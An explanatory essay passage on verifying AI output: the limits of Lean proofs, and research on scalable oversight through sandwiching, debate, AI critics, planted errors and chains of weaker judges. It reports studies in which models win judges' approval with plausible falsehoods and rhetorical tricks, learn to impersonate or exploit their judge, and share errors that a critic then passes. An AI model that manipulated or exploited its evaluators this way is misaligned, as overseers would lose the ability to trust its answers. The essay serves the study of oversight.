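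A paper can also claim more than its code proves. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with a Lean proof that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and according to a separate build report, Lean accepted the proof. The manuscripts also state that infinitely many such spaces exist, as GeekRadar explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), and that result goes beyond the one Lean checked.

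The kernel checks only whether a proof is correct, so it treats a trivial lemma and the Riemann hypothesis alike. Mathematicians agreed that the Riemann hypothesis was important long before anyone proved it, but they have no such agreement about a new theorem that an AI system proposes. Mathematicians also value a proof for its ideas. Two days after Alpöge's release, KIberblick wrote that nobody had yet understood his proof. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI similarly called its October release "the beginning, not the completion".

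### Claims that Lean cannot test

Formal checking is becoming much easier. Taylor gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that a rushed, badly executed effort would probably do lasting damage.

A more basic reason Lean can't check most research is that it shows only what follows from definitions and assumptions, while most scientific papers make claims about the world. Si and colleagues could not have used a proof to find out whether a new prompt would make a chatbot more accurate, because that depends on how the chatbot behaves. In the particle physics paper that GPT-5.2 reviewed, Lean could in principle check the algebra, but not whether the simulation described the detector correctly. Legal advice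 and translations seldom even have a formal statement to prove, because nobody can write down in advance exactly what would make them good.

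## Giving judges help from AI: debate, critique and tests with known answers

Lean can't check legal advice or a medical report, so a person has to judge them. When the work is too difficult for that person, an AI system could help by arguing about the answer or pointing out mistakes. Researchers call the study of such methods scalable oversight, and they usually call the rater a judge. It is hard to find out whether the help works because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for these methods. Judges who get help will probably feel better informed, but they may feel that way only because the AI has persuaded them.

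### Sandwiching

In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing these methods on questions that experts can answer but the judges can't. Her design, called sandwiching, needs a model that is better at some task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model that surpassed all experts, except that here the experts can check whether the answers are right.

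In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of live experts. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic and professional subjects. Others had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story from QuALITY, a reading test. Both groups could chat with an AI assistant however they liked.

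| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either did alone. Participants found it useful to ask about each possible answer in a fresh conversation, which exposed inconsistencies, and to request a quotation they could look up in the story. The results come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person in each group who did far better alone than the model. They also told participants the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible in a real case, although accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the work.

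The assistant also raised people's confidence, from 54% to 80% on exam questions, slightly more than it raised their accuracy. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers and weighted them by confidence, 84 of 100 answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were right. Some participants had accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. A judge who defers like this adds little to the model's own answer, and we can't tell from the judge's confidence when that answer is wrong.

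Suppose a method reaches 95% accuracy on questions with known answers. Using it on questions that no expert can answer requires assuming that judges will still understand the help they get, that the model's mistakes will be no harder to notice, and that the model will be as honest when nobody can check its answers. Researchers can test these assumptions on questions that experts can still answer, by developing a method on undergraduate questions and then trying it on questions that only specialists can answer. If accuracy held up over several such steps, that would be a reason to trust the next one, but not proof that it would work.

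A sandwiching experiment also stops working once the model overtakes the experts, so researchers need harder tasks as models improve. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who can't program but ask an AI to build software for them. It measures how close they come to what an expert supervisor would have achieved.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. Both copies see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards that copy.

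In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the one objection most likely to win, so the judge doesn't have to compare every advantage of every destination.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She then has to split that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge can settle the debate by checking whether that number is prime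 and whether Alice's sums add up. In theory, a judge who can do only short calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE this way, which is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a small image classifier as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won for 88.9% of images, even though a win required beating all nine wrong digits the liar could claim. However, the players could only show the judge real pixels, whereas real debaters mostly use words, which can be false.

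### Flaws that neither side can find

The method for primes also needs an opponent who knows which half of the range is wrong. Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is faulty. Bob has good reason to think her conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. If he challenges a step at random, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the step is sound and the judge will rule against him. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Alice may not know where the fault is either, so she doesn't have to lie about any particular step.

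The original theory of debate let the honest side do an astronomical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which the honest side can win with a feasible amount, even against a liar who can do vastly more. In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate, which deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. One side breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the estimator doesn't have to find the exact flaw. The guarantee holds only for arguments that are stable in a certain technical sense, and it is unclear how many real arguments meet that condition.

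These theorems also describe debaters who play well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) requires separate evidence that training has made a system good at debate and that good debating implies honesty. Experiments so far have mostly tested the more basic question of whether judges pick the right side.

### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters, both GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story, but the judge could not. They argued for different answers over three rounds and could quote from the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. In the comparison condition, usually called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

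| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate brought the human judges close to the 89% accuracy of people in earlier work who could read the stories. Accuracy rose to 94% when Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, which covered 65% of the questions.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by having them write several drafts and keeping the most convincing one. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from only one adviser. In debates, persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. A single adviser with a wrong answer had no opponent to contradict it. This is the best evidence that debate could make skill at winning approval useful to the judge, even though the same skill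 makes ordinary training on human ratings risky.

However, most of the benefit may have come from the software that verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without it, a debater could invent a different story. In one of their tests, AI judges did even better when they saw the quotations without the arguments. Extra rounds didn't help either, although debate is supposed to work by letting each side rebut the other.

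### When the judge can see everything

Real judges often cannot follow the reasoning, even when they have all the relevant documents. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and university-level science, and only three involved a text hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

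Debate beat a single adviser on every type of task, but the adviser was wrong half the time and so was easy to beat. A better comparison is with a judge who answers the question without help. Debate was clearly better than this only when text was hidden from the judge, and even then the weakest judge gained nothing. Showing the judge the text worked better than any debate about it. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and harmed the weakest and strongest judges. With four judges tested, a single p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence of a benefit.

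The researchers examined 12 debates on logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error itself, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. A debater can therefore refute a false argument and still lose if the judge can't tell that the refutation is sound.

Debate did have one advantage that overall accuracy conceals. When a lone adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges found it as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, judges rejected the model's wrong choices much more often, but also some of its right ones. Here is an invented example in which the model picks the right answer 84% of the time, as it did on these tasks:

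| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices that judges accept | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong choices that judges accept | 90% | 50% |
| Judges' accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| Accepted choices that are right | 84% | 89% |

Judges are less accurate here with debate than with one adviser, but their verdicts after a debate would be better for training because they approve fewer wrong answers. With one adviser, the judge is as likely to approve a wrong answer as a right one.

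In most of these experiments, one debater had to defend an answer it might not have chosen itself. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead uses questions on which two expert models really disagree, and compares debate with a format in which the models try to resolve their disagreement together.

### Human judges and newer debaters

Two experiments from October 2026 tested debate on larger groups of people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate or talking to a single adviser. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

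| Help for the judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Carro and colleagues emphasise a significant rise in one debate group's score, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). But that group started well below chance, so its score would also have risen if the debate had left everyone guessing. The other two debate groups are a useful check because they started near 50%. Across all three groups, about 59% of judges were right after a debate, up from 48%. That is clearly better than chance, but far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. Debate's lead over the single adviser could still be luck, because only about 80 people had an adviser.

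Discussion after the debate added almost nothing, but combining the judges' separate verdicts worked better. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Debate didn't consistently help AI judges. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79% (p = 0.068) and made no significant difference for three other commercial models. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, in which debate without hidden information helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognising right answers.

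In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters can win with rhetoric. AI debaters accused different suspects in four detective stories, and 369 people each read one debate and named the culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

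Only 30% of judges identified which side had used a trick. Those who did were less likely to choose that side than those who did not (48% compared with 63%). Ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. A model that had learned from thousands of verdicts which tricks work might have a larger effect.

More worryingly, the truthful side had little advantage. Judges were right 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, an average of about 52%. The side that spoke first therefore won around 60% of debates, whether or not it was telling the truth. Speaking order may not fully explain this, because there were only four stories and each kept the same order throughout. The task was also hard by design, since the innocent suspect in each debate was the one readers of the original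 story had suspected most.

The contrast with Khan and colleagues' results suggests that judges need evidence they can check more than they need someone to argue against the liar. In the detective stories, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Those who cited it may have been better judges anyway, and no experiment has yet shown that telling people to look for physical evidence improves their verdicts.

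### AI critics

A simpler kind of help is a model that lists the faults in a piece of work and leaves a person to judge it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained such a critic at OpenAI. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, read programs written by ChatGPT and commented on the lines it flagged as wrong.

Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one. They also ran an existing AI critic and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the same program, and the critic being trained was rewarded for the kind they preferred. Because the contractors already knew about one serious bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it, even if they could not have found it themselves.

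CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who had spent a median of 50 minutes on each program. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one.

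Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer false reports of bugs. Contractors therefore helped mainly by removing bad comments. They often deleted CriticGPT's suggestions and less often added their own, so a bug that it missed would probably stay in the program. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics could replace people's random mistakes with consistent ones, which a model in training could learn to exploit.

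The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not programs. Whenever the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious. Reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that had been called flawless. This shows that critics can find mistakes that raters overlook, but the comparison exaggerates how much they help, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged and some reviewers may have agreed with a criticism because it sounded right.

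### Planted errors

Inserted bugs can also measure how many errors an ordinary rater misses. Suppose a company has a large set of reports and plants one error in each of 40 of them. A rater who doesn't know which reports have changed finds 28 of the planted errors:

detection rate = planted errors found / planted errors = 28 / 40 = 70%

The same rater finds 35 genuine errors in the reports. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 35 / 0.7 = 50 of them, and the rater has missed about 15. With only 40 planted errors, the detection rate could be from about 55% to 82%, so the reports could contain between 43 and 64 genuine errors.

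The rater must also see reports that experts have confirmed to be free of errors. These reveal the rater's false alarm rate, which together with the detection rate gives d′.

The difficult part is planting realistic errors. If a rater catches 70% of planted errors and finds 35 genuine ones, there are about 50 genuine errors in total, assuming both kinds are equally easy to find. If genuine errors are only half as easy to find, the rater catches 35% of them, and there are about 100. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were harder to catch and more serious than the genuine ones that raters had reported. But that comparison was skewed toward easy genuine bugs, because it included only those somebody had already found. No such comparison can include the bugs that everyone missed, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to know about.

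### Errors that helper and author share

Adding an AI critic helps most when it catches errors the rater misses. Suppose the rater misses 12 of the 40 planted errors (30%) and the critic misses 8 (20%). If their misses are unrelated, together they miss about 6% (30% of 20%). If the rater also misses every error the critic misses, together they miss 20%, and the rater adds nothing to the critic. The company can see which case applies by counting the planted errors that neither of them found.

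That count can't reveal errors that the critic shares with the model that wrote the work. If both models learned the same false claim about a drug, the writer model will state it and the critic will accept it. The critic would probably catch an error that a person planted in the same sentence, because it would contradict what the critic learned. A critic could therefore score high on planted errors while approving every mistake the two models share. To find those mistakes, experts have to check a sample of the AI's own work, including passages that the critic passed.

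Different models seem to find similar problems. In the experiment with reviews of scientific papers, criticisms from two different models made the same point seven times as often as criticisms from two people. A developer who uses one model as both author and critic can expect even more overlap. Debaters who are copies of one model have the same weakness, because neither will challenge an error they share.

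Using different models on a panel of AI judges may help. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of seven AI judges, gave some true background beliefs and the others false ones, and let them discuss each debate. Discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1% when all seven judges were Claude Sonnet 4, but raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels drawn from five different models.

The difference also appeared in how judges responded to being outnumbered. In the panels of identical models, outnumbered judges who started with true beliefs gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who started with false beliefs switched to the correct answer 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also included models newer than Claude Sonnet 4, and each judge had a different persona, so the mix of models may not be the only cause. The researchers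 supplied the false beliefs, so the experiment doesn't measure how often different models naturally share them.

### When the gap between judge and model grows

This help has to keep working as the models under evaluation improve and human judges stay the same. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of the ability gap between debaters and judges, using AI judges of different strengths. It used Chatbot Arena ratings as a rough measure of general ability and gave each model separate ratings for judging and debating. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading judges when they debated. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth neither judging nor debating improved much with ability.

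From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often a judge would succeed against debaters 400 rating points stronger (odds of ten to one in an arena vote). The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other kinds of oversight. This comparison makes debate look better than it is. A judge guessing at random would pick the right side half the time, so at that gap, debate as they ran it gives the judge almost no help. They also found that success falls further as the system under evaluation gets stronger, even if the gap stays the same.

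The estimate allows for closing a large gap in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If one big step works 50% of the time and two smaller steps each work 75% of the time, the two steps are better because they both succeed 56% of the time. But five steps that each work 85% of the time all succeed only 44% of the time, so adding stages eventually makes things worse. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which would be wrong if the first model passed a mistake on to all the others.

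Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, and training could change the results in either direction. According to Carro and colleagues, the Google DeepMind experiment in which a model learned to impersonate its judge also provided the first evidence that training with debate reduces such cheating. They cite another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge. The researchers could detect this because they had the correct answers, whereas a developer who trained debaters on questions without known answers would see only that the debaters were winning more often.
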